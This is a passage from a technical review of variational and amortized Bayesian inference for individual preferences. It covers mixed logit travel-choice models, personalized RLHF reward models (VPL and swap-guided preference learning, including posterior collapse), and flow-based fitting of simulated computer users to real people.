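Even here, the ELBO needs an approximation because it contains the average of log Z(θₙ) under q. Z is easy to compute at any single θₙ, but this average has no closed form. Early variational methods replaced the average with a bound or a Taylor expansion, and used Gaussians for the tastes.

Braun and McAuliffe (2008), in *Variational inference for large-scale models of discrete choice*, concluded that "variational bias is negligible" in the mixed logit model. They simulated 32 populations of 250 to 25,000 people, with each person making 25 choices from 3 or 12 items. They measured error as the largest difference, over all sets of items, between the true and estimated probability that an average person chooses an item in the set. This error never exceeded 3 percentage points for any method. MCMC ran out of memory on the eight largest data sets. On the other 24, MCMC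 was more accurate 12 times and the fully Bayesian variational method 11 times, with one tie. For 25,000 people with varied tastes choosing among 12 items with ten attributes, they gave the running time as two days for MCMC and an hour for the variational method. They still advised using MCMC whenever possible.

Later comparisons mostly agree. Tan (2014), in *Stochastic variational inference for large-scale discrete choice models using adaptive batch sizes*, also found competitive accuracy with less computation. *Bayesian Estimation of Mixed Multinomial Logit Models* (2019) reports that variational methods match MCMC in prediction and in recovering the true parameters, except for those that use one particular bound for the difficult average. The best of them are up to 16 times faster. Schmidt (2026), in *Bayesian Machine Learning Methods For Large Scale Demand Estimation*, is a little less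 favourable. In a related model that describes shoppers and products by a few hidden factors, MCMC predicted best and variational inference slightly worse, but MCMC was too slow for the full supermarket dataset.

These results cover predictions and point estimates, and an approximation can get both right while misstating the uncertainty. Braun and McAuliffe show that the two posteriors look alike near the mean in one of their scenarios, but they do not measure how often the variational intervals contain the true values.

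### An amortized network for individual tastes

Rodrigues also aimed to remove the earlier methods' dependence on convenient priors and their need for a separate Gaussian for every person. His method estimates the difficult average by drawing θₙ from q and computing Z(θₙ) exactly for each draw, which makes the gradient estimate unbiased.

Fitting a separate Gaussian for each person becomes unwieldy because a mean and a full covariance for five tastes take 20 numbers, or a million for 50,000 people. Instead, a neural network computes each person's Gaussian from their choices. It condenses each choice occasion (the options, their features and the person's pick) into a short vector. It then takes the largest value of each entry across occasions, which lets it accept any number of choices per person, and passes the result through further layers. The output is the mean and covariance of a Gaussian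 over θₙ, so the amortized part of the method contains no flow.

In the tests, simulated people chose among five options based on three weights shared by everyone and five that varied from person to person. Rodrigues compared his method with Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that updates one group of parameters at a time, and with maximum simulated likelihood, the standard method that yields a single best estimate. The table gives averages over 30 repetitions for the sampler and the full network. Errors are root-mean-square distances from the true values.

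| People (choices each) | Method | Run time (s) | Error in ζ | Error in θₙ | Error in Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5) | Gibbs | 227 | 0.095 | 0.777 | 0.213 |
| | Network | 176 | 0.097 | 0.799 | 0.285 |
| 2,000 (10) | Gibbs | 1,257 | 0.036 | 0.657 | 0.075 |
| | Network | 147 | 0.038 | 0.660 | 0.088 |
| 5,000 (10) | Gibbs | 4,910 | 0.022 | 0.656 | 0.047 |
| | Network | 155 | 0.028 | 0.661 | 0.079 |
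| 10,000 (10) | Network | 156 | 0.022 | 0.663 | 0.075 |
| 50,000 (10) | Network | 648 | 0.021 | 0.669 | 0.093 |

With 5,000 people, the network was about 32 times faster than Gibbs sampling and 58 times faster than simulated likelihood, which took two and a half hours. Beyond that size, both of the other methods needed more than the machine's 64 GB of memory. Some of the speed comes from hardware, since the network ran on a graphics processor and the other two methods ran on eight CPU cores.

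The network's accuracy held up well for individual tastes, where five or ten choices per person limit every method about equally. Its likelihood was also close, worse by 34 log units over 50,000 choices at 5,000 people. It did less well on the covariance Ω, where its error levelled off at around 0.08 while Gibbs sampling's kept falling as data accumulated, as one would expect if the approximation has a bias that more data cannot remove. Separate Gaussians did far worse on the largest data set, taking almost an hour and giving an error in Ω of 0.834.

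A trained network can also estimate the tastes of people it has never seen. After training on 500 people, its error in θₙ was 0.883 for new people and 0.670 for those in the training set. With 10,000 people, the errors were closer, at 0.694 and 0.659. The log-likelihood per choice for new people improved from −1.36 to −1.27, compared with −1.61 for random guessing among five options. Rodrigues appears to have scored the network on the same choices it received as input, so these figures measure how well it transfers to new people, not how well it predicts their next choices.

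### What the flow added

A separate experiment uses a flow only for the population mean ζ, a vector of five numbers. It keeps a Gaussian for every θₙ and doesn't use the amortized network. The flow uses Sylvester layers, which extend the planar layers of Rezende and Mohamed by moving each point along several directions at once. To make a Gaussian less suitable, Rodrigues gave ζ a log-normal prior, which is skewed and allows only positive values. The scores below are log-likelihoods of all the simulated choices, with the integral over tastes estimated from random draws.

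| People × choices each | Gaussian | Flow | Gain per choice | Run time, Gaussian and flow (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 × 5 | −3,025 | −3,020 | 0.0020 | 222, 272 |
| 500 × 10 | −6,238 | −6,227 | 0.0022 | 222, 268 |
| 2,000 × 5 | −12,283 | −12,261 | 0.0022 | 232, 279 |
| 2,000 × 10 | −25,144 | −25,093 | 0.0026 | 232, 278 |

The flow made the average observed choice only about 0.2% more probable and took a fifth longer to train. Scores varied between runs by 46 to 148 units, mostly far more than the flow's gains, though the flow scored higher in all four settings. Rodrigues reports no parameter errors, held-out likelihoods or MCMC results for this experiment.

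The pattern of the gains also makes it doubtful that the flow's more flexible shape produced them. As data accumulate, the posterior for five population means narrows and approaches a Gaussian whatever the prior, so a better shape should add a few log units at most, even in a large data set. But the gain grew from 5 to 51 units, roughly in proportion to the number of choices. More likely, the flow's estimates were closer to the best-fitting values, perhaps because the flow was easier to optimize. Comparing the ELBOs would have been more informative, since they track the reverse KL divergence directly.

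*Scaling Bayesian inference of mixed multinomial logit models to large datasets* (Rodrigues, 2022), a later version of the work, uses a harder test. One population mean, ζ₁, enters the utility as exp(ζ₁), which is meant to force a non-Gaussian posterior. With 500 people and five choices each, the Gaussian approximation scored −3,653, the log-normal −3,564 and the flow −3,492. The flow scored 161 units higher than the Gaussian, which makes the probability of an average choice about 6.6% higher, and took a quarter longer to run.

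This is the best result for a flow in the mixed logit model, but the plots of the fitted distributions make it harder to interpret. The flow places ζ₁ between about −1 and −0.25, a range that a Gaussian could easily cover. The fitted Gaussian instead stretches from roughly −4 to 4, which looks more like failed optimization than a poor choice of distribution. The log-normal approximation cannot produce negative values, so it could not have matched the flow's fit. Without an MCMC run on the same data, nobody can tell how close the flow came to the true posterior.

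### Intervals that are too narrow

The 2022 version also includes data on 43,778 real trips in London by people who walked, drove or took public transport. The amortized method took 496 seconds, compared with 4,856 for Gibbs sampling and 10,588 for simulated likelihood. It was about ten times faster than Gibbs sampling but lost accuracy, whereas Rodrigues claims in the abstract that the method achieves speedups of "multiple orders of magnitude" on large data sets without loss of accuracy.

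For five of the nine weights, the amortized posterior's standard deviation was less than half that of Gibbs sampling. The amortized estimate of the weight on travel time for business trips was −1.929 with a standard deviation of 0.016, whereas Gibbs sampling gave −1.718 with a standard deviation of 0.051. An interval of two standard deviations around the amortized estimate excludes both the Gibbs mean and the simulated-likelihood estimate of −1.815. The weight on cost was −0.412 under the amortized posterior and −0.683 under Gibbs sampling. As a result, the price of time for trips between home and work (the mean time weight divided by the mean cost weight) was about 80% higher under the amortized posterior, enough to change the case for a faster railway line. The Gibbs sampler may have used a different prior for Ω, which could explain some of the gap between the estimates but is unlikely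 to explain intervals a third as wide.

So the claim that variational bias is negligible holds up for average predictions in simulations and fails for uncertainty on these real data. The likely culprit is an assumption of independence. The approximation treats ζ and the individual tastes as unrelated, although in the true posterior they move together. A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose that a single taste varies across N people with variance ω², and that each person's choices measure it with Gaussian error of variance s². Under a flat prior, the posterior variance of the population mean is

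(ω² + s²) / N

but the best approximation that assumes independence has variance

ω² / N

because it behaves as if everybody's tastes were already known. If s² = 3ω², which can happen when people make few choices each, the reported standard deviation is half the correct one.

Replacing the Gaussian for ζ with a flow would not help in this example. If the approximation treats ζ and the individual tastes θₙ as independent, the best distribution for ζ is already a Gaussian, and it is too narrow. Correcting this would require modeling ζ and the individual tastes jointly with a flow, or making the distribution of each θₙ depend on ζ. Rodrigues's flow has neither feature, and the London comparison did not use a flow.

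Two other groups address the dependence without flows. In *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020) study a model in which a person's tastes also shift from one occasion to the next. Their first formulation severely underestimated how much people differ. They avoided the problem by rewriting a person's taste on each occasion as their usual taste plus an independent deviation, which left the underlying model unchanged. The revised method was 2.8 to 17.7 times faster than MCMC and simulated likelihood, with comparable or better accuracy.

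Zhang, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2026), in *Conjugating Variational Inference for Large Mixed Multinomial Logit Models and Consumer Choice*, let the Gaussian for each decision-maker's tastes θₙ depend on the population parameters. They approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic, which combines with the Gaussian population distribution to give the Gaussian for θₙ directly. They report that their method competes well with Rodrigues's amortized method in simulations with up to 5 million observations. They also apply it to more than half a million pasta sales in 381 American stores, treating each store as one decision-maker with 56 to 76 tastes.

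### When the choice model is wrong

The choice model assumes that the noise is independent across options. In the commuter example, the odds of driving rather than walking are about 4.5 to 1, and the model predicts the same odds if the train stops running, even if train passengers would mostly switch to cars. Mixed logit relaxes this restriction for the population as a whole, but not for one person with given tastes.

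*MixDPO* (2026), a paper on aligning language models with people whose preferences differ, cites McFadden and Train's theorem that mixed logit can approximate any model of utility plus noise arbitrarily well. *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* (Huch and Keane, 2026) argues that this approximation requires a flexible form of utility and a flexible population distribution, and that analysts know neither in practice. Using data on households' laundry detergent purchases, Huch and Keane strongly reject independent noise even after allowing tastes to vary richly between households. Allowing correlated noise materially changed their predictions of which products people would switch to.

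With correlated noise, the choice probabilities are integrals over the noise and have no simple formula. Huch and Keane train a network once to approximate these probabilities and their derivatives for any utilities and correlations, and then reuse it. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, estimates from the network matched or beat those from the standard simulator. They amortize the likelihood rather than the posterior and estimate parameters by maximum likelihood. Because their network is differentiable, it could also supply the log-likelihood for training a flow with the ELBO, but they do not test this.

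## Individual users' preferences in language-model training

Economists modelling train journeys list the features in advance, so their models only have to learn how much each one matters. In language-model training, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a neural network has to learn from their choices both what distinguishes the answers and how much people care about it. Z(θ) is again easy to compute, since each choice has two options. Individual preferences are hard to learn because users want different things and each supplies only a few comparisons. Researchers have fitted an approximate posterior for each user, first with Gaussians and then with a normalizing flow. The main experiments use simulated users, so they provide only indirect evidence about human reward.

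### One reward for everybody

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fitting a language model to people's preferences, starts from a collection of comparisons. Each consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. A reward model, typically a language model whose output layer returns a single number, assigns the reward r(x, y) to a response. Training minimizes the average of

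log(1 + exp(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)))

which is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1. Further training then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn a high reward.

This procedure treats the comparisons as if one person made them all. Suppose that 60% of users always prefer the shorter of two answers and 40% the longer. The best single reward scores the shorter answer higher by log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41, as though everyone mildly preferred it, and mispredicts every choice made by the 40%.

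### A Gaussian for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user a vector of latent (unobserved) numbers. They call the vector z, but it corresponds to θ here, because it fixes the user's reward r(x, y, θ) once the network is trained. Their method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), trains two networks together. An encoder takes a user's comparisons D, which a language model has already turned into vectors, and returns the mean and variances of a Gaussian q(θ | D). A decoder takes a draw from q along with a new response and returns a reward. The two networks maximize

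E_q[log P(y_w preferred to y_l | θ)] − w · KL(q(θ | D) ‖ prior)

where w is the KL weight. The derivation gives an ELBO with w = 1, but in practice users of the method tune w.

VPL is amortized in the same way as Rodrigues's network for travel choices, but there each entry of θ has a fixed meaning. In VPL, the decoder determines what the entries mean, and it changes during training, so the exact posterior changes too. Training also keeps only a single estimate of the decoder's weights, so q describes uncertainty about the user but not about the decoder.

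Realistic data from many people with conflicting preferences did not exist at scale, so Poddar's team built their own data sets. For Pets, GPT-4 generated sentences about birds, dogs, cats and rabbits. Two types of simulated user both rank birds first and rabbits last but disagree about the order of dogs and cats. The harder UltraFeedback-P (UF-P) uses a public collection of responses scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user ranks responses by one of these scores. UF-P-2 has two types of user, one ranking by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and UF-P-4 has a type for each of the four scores.

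With the small language model GPT-2, VPL correctly predicted 74.75% of choices on UF-P-2 and 61.49% on UF-P-4, compared with 49.84% and 53.48% for a single reward. The single reward could not have beaten chance on UF-P-2 because Poddar and colleagues had removed every pair on which the two types of user agreed or were indifferent. On each remaining pair, any single reward is right for exactly one type. When they used only one type of user, the two methods scored 77.16% and 77.04%, so the latent vector did not meaningfully reduce accuracy when there were no differences between types to learn.

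The spread of q helped choose questions in simulated robot tasks. Selecting them by how much they should reveal about θ took half as many queries as selecting them at random to reach the same performance.

### Posterior collapse

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran VPL with two newer language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it often learned nothing about individual users. The encoder returned the same Gaussian for everyone, close to the prior, and the reward no longer depended on θ. This failure is called posterior collapse and is well known in variational autoencoders, the family of models that VPL adapts. Kim and Kim say they are the first to report it in preference learning.

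Collapse is hard to escape once it sets in. For a coordinate with mean μ and variance s², and a standard normal prior, the KL term is

½ · (μ² + s² − 1 − log s²)

which is zero only at μ = 0 and s² = 1. If the decoder makes no use of θ, the encoder gains nothing by moving away from that point. If the encoder returns the same distribution for everyone, the decoder gains nothing by using θ. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, from which it can predict many choices without knowing the user.

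A collapsed q can still be a perfect approximation. When the reward does not depend on θ, a user's choices carry no information about θ, so the exact posterior is the prior, which a Gaussian matches exactly. The failure is in the joint training of the encoder and decoder. In that state, a flow's extra flexibility has no approximation error to remove, so a flow can help only by changing the course of training.

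Kim and Kim measure collapse by counting active units, the coordinates of θ whose posterior mean has a variance above 0.005 across users. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units with either language model at any of the three KL weights they tried (3 × 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁵). Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a single reward. With weights this small, the KL term can pull q to the prior only if the likelihood gains almost nothing from θ. On UF-P-2 with the 3B model, the smallest weight led to collapse, while the middle one left 88% of units active. Too strong a KL penalty would have produced the opposite pattern, so the encoder more likely failed to find a usable signal. This fits Kim and Kim's remark that diverse textual preferences are noisy and hard to compress.

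A latent vector can have many active units without being useful. In the run with 88% active units, VPL predicted 62.37% of choices correctly, compared with 62.25% for a single reward.

### A fictitious user with swapped choices

The remedy starts from an experiment on Pets. Kim and Kim created a fictitious user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a real user's comparisons, then gave the swapped comparisons to a trained VPL encoder. The output stayed the same if the encoder had collapsed; otherwise, the mean changed sign and the variances barely changed, so the fictitious user's Gaussian was a mirror image of the original.

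They turned this observation into a guidance loss. Let μ and ℓ be the vectors of means and log-variances for the real user, and μ′ and ℓ′ those for the swapped one. The loss is

½ · (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½ · (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first term is 0 if the means point in opposite directions and 1 if they coincide, as they do when the encoder ignores which response the user chose. The second term penalizes differences between the log-variances, and η = 0.1 keeps it small. Training adds this loss to the negative of the VPL objective with a weight of 10⁻⁵.

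The mirror image is correct if changing the sign of θ reverses every difference in reward and the prior is symmetric around zero. The probability that θ produces the swapped choices then equals the probability that −θ produces the original ones, so the swapped user's posterior is the original posterior reflected through zero. But users also share some preferences. Everyone in Pets ranks birds above rabbits, so the sign of these differences in reward should not depend on θ. The guidance loss therefore imposes a symmetry that the exact posterior only partly has.

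### A flow with a divided context

In the full method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), the encoder's Gaussian becomes the base distribution of a flow. A sample from it passes through a stack of inverse autoregressive layers, whose final output is θ. Each layer's shifts and scales depend on the layer's input and on a context c, another encoder output that carries information about the user.

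Nothing in a standard layer preserves the mirror symmetry, so Kim and Kim divide the context in what they call a Preferential Inverse Autoregressive Flow, or P-IAF. The encoder also processes the swapped comparisons and returns a second context c′. The two parts are

c_d = ½ · (c − c′) and c_s = ½ · (c + c′)

For example, if c = (3, 1) and c′ = (−1, 1), then c_d = (2, 0) and c_s = (1, 1). Swapping the user's choices reverses the sign of c_d and leaves c_s unchanged. P-IAF uses c_d only in the shift, which moves the distribution, and c_s only in the scale, which sets its width.

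Kim and Kim derive an upper bound on how far the swapped user's predicted preferences depart from a mirror image. The bound for a plain flow has two extra terms that come from mixing the two kinds of context. A tighter bound makes the design plausible but does not prove that the actual departure is smaller.

The last component, adaptive latent conditioning, changes the decoder. VPL appends θ to the vector that represents a response, whereas SPL uses θ to compute a scale and a shift for every entry of that vector. Kim and Kim expect θ to have less influence when the user's preferences are uncertain, but the design does not enforce this, because the conditioning network receives θ and not the spread of q.

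The additions take little computation. Training on UF-P-4 with the 8B model took 23.9 GPU hours, against 23.8 for VPL.

### Accuracy with and without the flow

Kim and Kim trained on 4,000 samples for Pets, 55,636 for UF-P-2 and 111,272 for UF-P-4. Each sample counts as a separate user with at most eight comparisons, although UF-P-4 contains only four types of user. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons in which the preferred response received the higher reward, averaged over three random seeds. All variational methods use a latent vector of 1,024 numbers and w = 3 × 10⁻⁶.

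| Method | UF-P-2, 3B | UF-P-4, 3B | UF-P-2, 8B | UF-P-4, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 62.25 | 57.07 | 62.59 | 57.40 |
| VPL (Gaussian) | 62.37 | 57.03 | 62.66 | 57.14 |
| VPL with a plain flow | 62.35 | 58.01 | 62.82 | 58.65 |
| SPL with a plain flow | 63.09 | 59.50 | 63.26 | 60.56 |
| Full SPL (P-IAF) | 63.28 | 61.56 | 63.71 | 62.21 |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the plain flow. On UF-P-4, it adds 1.0 points with the 3B model and 1.5 with the 8B model, more than the variation between seeds. On UF-P-2, it adds essentially nothing. The fourth row includes both the guidance loss and latent conditioning, so its gain over the third may not come from guidance alone. Replacing the plain flow with P-IAF adds another 2.1 points on UF-P-4 with the 3B model and 1.7 with the 8B model.

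These scores are not comparable with those from the earlier GPT-2 experiments. A single reward reaches 62% on this version of UF-P-2, which would be impossible if the two types of user were equally common and disagreed on every pair. The data evidently include many pairs on which both types agree. Personalization cannot help on those pairs, which limits how much the methods' scores can differ.

On Pets, full SPL predicted every choice with both language models. VPL scored 99.67% with the 3B model but 75.33% with the 8B model.

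A further test on UF-P-4 with the 8B model switches the components on and off.

| Guidance loss | P-IAF | Latent conditioning | Accuracy (%) | Active units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 57.18 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 56.95 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 56.87 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 59.10 | 11.03 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 62.08 | 93.07 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 62.14 | 94.24 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 62.21 | 96.19 |

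Every version without the flow collapsed. P-IAF alone gained about two points, and adding either of the other components brought accuracy to 62%. Once P-IAF and latent conditioning were in place, the guidance loss added only 0.13 points. (P-IAF without the guidance loss still uses the swapped user to divide the context.)

The results differ for the 3B model. Removing the guidance loss from full SPL lowered accuracy on UF-P-4 from 61.56% to 58.53%, but reduced active units only from 82% to 79%. A Gaussian with the guidance loss avoided collapse without a flow, with 46% of units active, but its accuracy was only 57.56%. So the components that matter depend on the language model, and two models are too few to show why.

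Accuracy on UF-P-4 rose from 60.58% with one flow layer to 62.21% with two, then fell to 61.92% with four. Kim and Kim take the drop as a sign of unnecessary flexibility, but it is close in size to the variation between seeds elsewhere in the study.

To simulate careless users, Kim and Kim flipped a quarter of the preference pairs in UF-P-4 and retrained the 3B model. Full SPL still scored 61.41%. The test labels were presumably clean, since a method that is right 61.56% of the time would score only about 56% if a quarter of the test labels were flipped too. Without latent conditioning, accuracy fell to 58.08%. When they also removed the guidance loss, leaving only P-IAF, the model collapsed and scored 56.92%, so a flow alone is not enough to prevent collapse.

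The advantage also shrank when users supplied only two to four comparisons. SPL predicted 58.12% of choices correctly, and a single reward predicted 56.94%. An accurate posterior would matter most for these users, because several values of θ remain plausible.

### The KL weight and the shape of the posterior

The fitted distribution is not an approximation of the Bayesian posterior in the strict sense, because w is far too small. The objective averages the log-likelihood over a user's comparisons. If D contains n comparisons and the decoder is fixed, the best possible q is

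q(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · ∏ P(choice i | θ)^(1/(n·w))

where the product runs over the n choices. Bayes' theorem requires an exponent of 1, and so w = 1/n, or 0.125 for eight comparisons. At w = 3 × 10⁻⁶ the exponent is about 42,000, and eight comparisons count as much as 333,000. Over the whole range of weights tested, they count as much as 33,000 to 3.3 million. These figures understate the problem, since Kim and Kim also vary the weight in cycles between zero and its full value during training.

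A one-dimensional example shows the effect on the uncertainty. Let θ be the reward difference between two responses, with a standard normal prior, and suppose a user picks each response four times in eight comparisons. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.6. At w = 3 × 10⁻⁶, the best q has a standard deviation of about 0.0035, roughly 170 times too narrow, even though the user showed no preference.

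Poddar and colleagues go further and list a KL weight of w = 0 for their UF-P experiments. Without the KL term, the objective is an average of log-likelihoods under q. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the best q puts all its mass on a single θ. Small weights are a reasonable choice when the goal is accurate prediction and posterior collapse is a problem, but the spread of q then no longer measures how uncertain θ remains given the comparisons.

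Kim and Kim's explanation for the flow's gain is open to doubt. They argue that a Gaussian, with its single peak, cannot capture complex preferences, whereas a flow can represent several peaks. But if the objective favours a distribution close to a spike, its shape hardly matters, and a narrow Gaussian would work as well. Separating four types of user does not require several peaks either, because each user has their own distribution, and four groups of Gaussians with different means are enough. One user's posterior would have several peaks if, for example, their comparisons fitted two types equally well. The published plots show only one point per user, so they cannot show whether the flow represents such cases.

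The context vector could also explain the gain, because it gives information about the user a second route from the encoder to θ, which the Gaussian version lacks. A simple control would keep this route but make the shifts and scales depend only on the context, not on the layer's input, so that the distribution remained Gaussian. If accuracy stayed at 62%, the extra route would account for the gain, and if it fell to 57%, the non-Gaussian shape would. Kim and Kim do not report this control.

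They do not measure calibration or compare the flow with a sampled posterior either. Both checks would be fairly easy. With the decoder fixed, the likelihood of a user's eight comparisons is a product of eight Bradley-Terry probabilities, so ordinary MCMC could sample θ. The simulated users allow an even simpler check. Each belongs to one of four types and always chooses the option its type scores higher, so every comparison rules out the types that score the other option higher. If two equally common types remain after all eight comparisons, the correct prediction for a pair on which they disagree is 50%, and the flow's predictions could be compared with that.

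### Simulated users and rival methods

GPT-4, not a person, scored the responses in UF-P, and a rule turned one of four scores into preferences. Real users combine many considerations, weigh them differently from topic to topic and sometimes contradict themselves. A method that can separate four fixed types of user may therefore be unable to represent real users.

*PerSPL* (2026) presents a different method with a similar name and compares it with VPL and several others over five seeds, on data sets that include Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers. Its baselines do not include the swap-guided method, and there still seems to be no independent replication of Kim and Kim's results. On Chatbot Arena, *PerSPL* scores VPL on all comparisons pooled together but scores most other methods by averaging accuracy over users, so those results are less directly comparable.

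Dong, Hu and colleagues observe in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that the field has no standard way to evaluate personalized preference learning. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses a test that would also suit flows. It predicts a user's held-out choices with the reward fitted to that user, then with the reward fitted to another user chosen at random. The difference in accuracy measures how much of the personal part of the reward is specific to that user, which active units cannot measure. In a related check, Kim and Kim replaced the inferred θ with random noise from the prior. This hardly changed the predictions of collapsed VPL but did change those of SPL.

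Later variational work has not generally adopted flows. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) keeps a Gaussian for each user and changes the prior. Other methods use no latent distribution. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, 2026) represents each user by a human-readable text summary. LoRe, a baseline in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), represents each user by weights on reward functions that all users share.

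Such weights would also simplify a Bayesian treatment. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed functions, the log of each Bradley-Terry probability and the log of a Gaussian prior are both concave in the weights, so the posterior over a user's weights has a single peak whatever the user chooses. The posterior can still be skewed when there are few comparisons, but the separate peaks that Kim and Kim want a flow to capture can arise only with a nonlinear decoder like theirs.

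## Simulated users and decision-makers: posteriors without a likelihood

A one-line formula gives the probability that a user chooses one answer over another, but nobody has such a formula for the path of a mouse cursor or the pauses and corrections of someone typing on a phone. Researchers who study how people use computers instead write simulators that generate behaviour step by step from assumptions about eyesight, memory and movement. Neural posterior estimation can fit a simulator to an individual without a likelihood formula. In *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023) did this with a normalizing flow for more than a thousand real people. Most of the parameters they inferred describe abilities, so their results are direct evidence about flows and human behaviour but only indirect evidence about human reward.

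### A program instead of a formula

One simulator imitates a person looking for an item in an eight-item menu. At each step, the simulated user looks at an item, selects one, or declares the target missing. It perceives the item it looks at, sometimes glimpses neighbouring items, and sometimes recalls the entire menu. Within these limits, it acts to maximize its expected reward.

The parameters θ are the time taken to fixate an item, the time taken to select it, the probability of recalling the menu, and the probability of glimpsing neighbouring items. The data from a real person are only four numbers: the mean and standard deviation of their search times when the target is present, and the same two when it is absent. Computing the probability of these numbers for a given θ would require summing over every sequence of glances, recollections and decisions that could have produced them.

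Earlier studies used approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which runs the simulator at many values of θ and favours those whose output resembles the record. ABC needs no likelihood, but the search must start over for each new record. Fitting the menu simulator once to one group's pooled data took 37 hours.

### From simulated people to a real one

For menu search, the procedure of Moon and colleagues has four steps.

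1. Draw 262,000 values of θ from the prior. Fixation times centre on 300 milliseconds, for example, and the probability of recall is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate 256 searches for each θ, 67 million in total.
3. Train a conditional flow on the pairs of θ and simulated behaviour.
4. Feed in a real person's record, and draw 1,000 values of θ from the flow.

The second step contains a planning problem, because the best way to search a menu depends on the searcher's memory and eyesight. Training a separate policy (the rule that picks actions) for every θ would take far too long, so Moon and colleagues train a single policy network that takes θ as an extra input and learns to act well for the whole range of simulated people.

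In the third step, training minimizes the forward KL divergence. When a record contains many trials, the encoder that condenses it for the flow uses attention, which computes weighted averages over the trials, so neither their number nor their order matters. The flow has five steps, each of which, according to the *Supplementary Material for “Amortized Inference with User Simulations”*, rescales the coordinates, mixes them and applies a coupling layer that transforms both halves of the coordinates in turn. The whole estimator for menu search has only 34,500 trainable parameters.

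### Abilities, timings and one bias

Moon and colleagues used two other simulators. In one, the user clicks on a moving target with a mouse. In the other, the user types on a touchscreen with one finger and divides attention between the keys and the text. The table shows how well the peak of the flow's posterior recovered the true parameters of 100 simulated people. R² is the share of variance explained, and 1 means perfect recovery.

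| Task | Parameter | Type | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu search | Duration of a fixation | Timing | 0.74 |
| | Duration of a selection | Timing | 0.87 |
| | Probability of recalling the menu | Ability | 0.82 |
| | Probability of glimpsing neighbours | Ability | 0.33 |
| Pointing | Noise in vision | Ability | 0.94 |
| | Noise in movement | Ability | 0.38 |
| | Precision of the internal clock | Ability | 0.67 |
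| | Longest movement planned ahead | Ability | 0.96 |
| Typing | Probability of noticing an error without looking at the text | Ability | 0.82 |
| | Speed–accuracy bias | Closest to a preference | 0.71 |
| | Motor resources of the finger | Ability | 0.96 |

None of these is a weight in a reward function. The speed–accuracy bias comes closest, since a person can decide to type fast and carelessly, but the simulator models it as a property of finger movements. The bias is also hard to infer. In simulations, its recovery levelled off only at about 128 typing trials, compared with 16 for motor resources, and the real typists completed an average of 13.5 trials each.

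Networks trained on simulated data can also infer a person's goal. In *Real-time 3D Target Inference via Biomechanical Simulation*, Moon, Liao and colleagues (2024) pre-train a network on simulated arm movements and use it to infer which target a user intends to select. An intended target is a momentary goal, much narrower than a reward function that ranks everything the person could do.

### Hours of training, milliseconds of inference

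| Task | Real people | Simulation and training | Inference per record | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu search | 18 | 11.5 hours | 10 ms | ABC, 37 hours for one group fit |
| Pointing | 20 | 37 hours | 125 ms | ABC, 30 hours for 20 people |
| Typing | 1,057 | 29 hours | 15 ms | Values from the literature, or set by hand |

Training the flow for menu search took less time than a single fit with ABC. For pointing, the earlier study had already sped up ABC with a policy network that takes θ as an input, cutting the time to an hour and a half per person. At that rate, the flow saves time only after about 25 people, so it took longer overall for the 20 in the experiment. Amortization is indispensable for the typing data, where ABC would have needed 66 days to fit 1,057 people at an hour and a half each, whereas the trained network took 20 seconds.

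These are comparisons with ABC, which is itself approximate. Without a likelihood, Moon and colleagues had no MCMC posterior to check the flow against.

### Results on real people

The pointing data allow an unusually direct test because separate experiments had measured each participant's visual noise, motor noise and timing precision. The table compares how well inference recovers the true values in simulation with how well it recovers these measured values.

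| Parameter | Flow, simulated people | Flow, real people | ABC, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in vision | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Noise in movement | 0.38 | 0.37 | failed |
| Precision of the clock | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The drop for visual noise, from 0.94 to 0.23, has several possible causes. The 20 volunteers may differ less from one another than simulated people drawn from the whole prior, which would lower R² even if the errors stayed the same size. The separate measurements also contain errors, and the simulator may misrepresent how people see moving targets. With only 20 people, the ranking of the flow and ABC is uncertain.

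Moon and colleagues also simulated each person with the fitted parameters and compared the simulations with held-out trials. Individual fits came closest to the real behaviour on 9 of 12 measures for menu search, 5 of 9 for pointing and 10 of 12 for typing. In typing, the error in average speed was 1.8 words per minute, compared with 6.8 using parameter values from the literature. Much of this gain comes from fitting each person separately, which ABC could also do given enough time. When both methods fitted the menu data as a single group, Moon and colleagues found no noticeable difference in accuracy.

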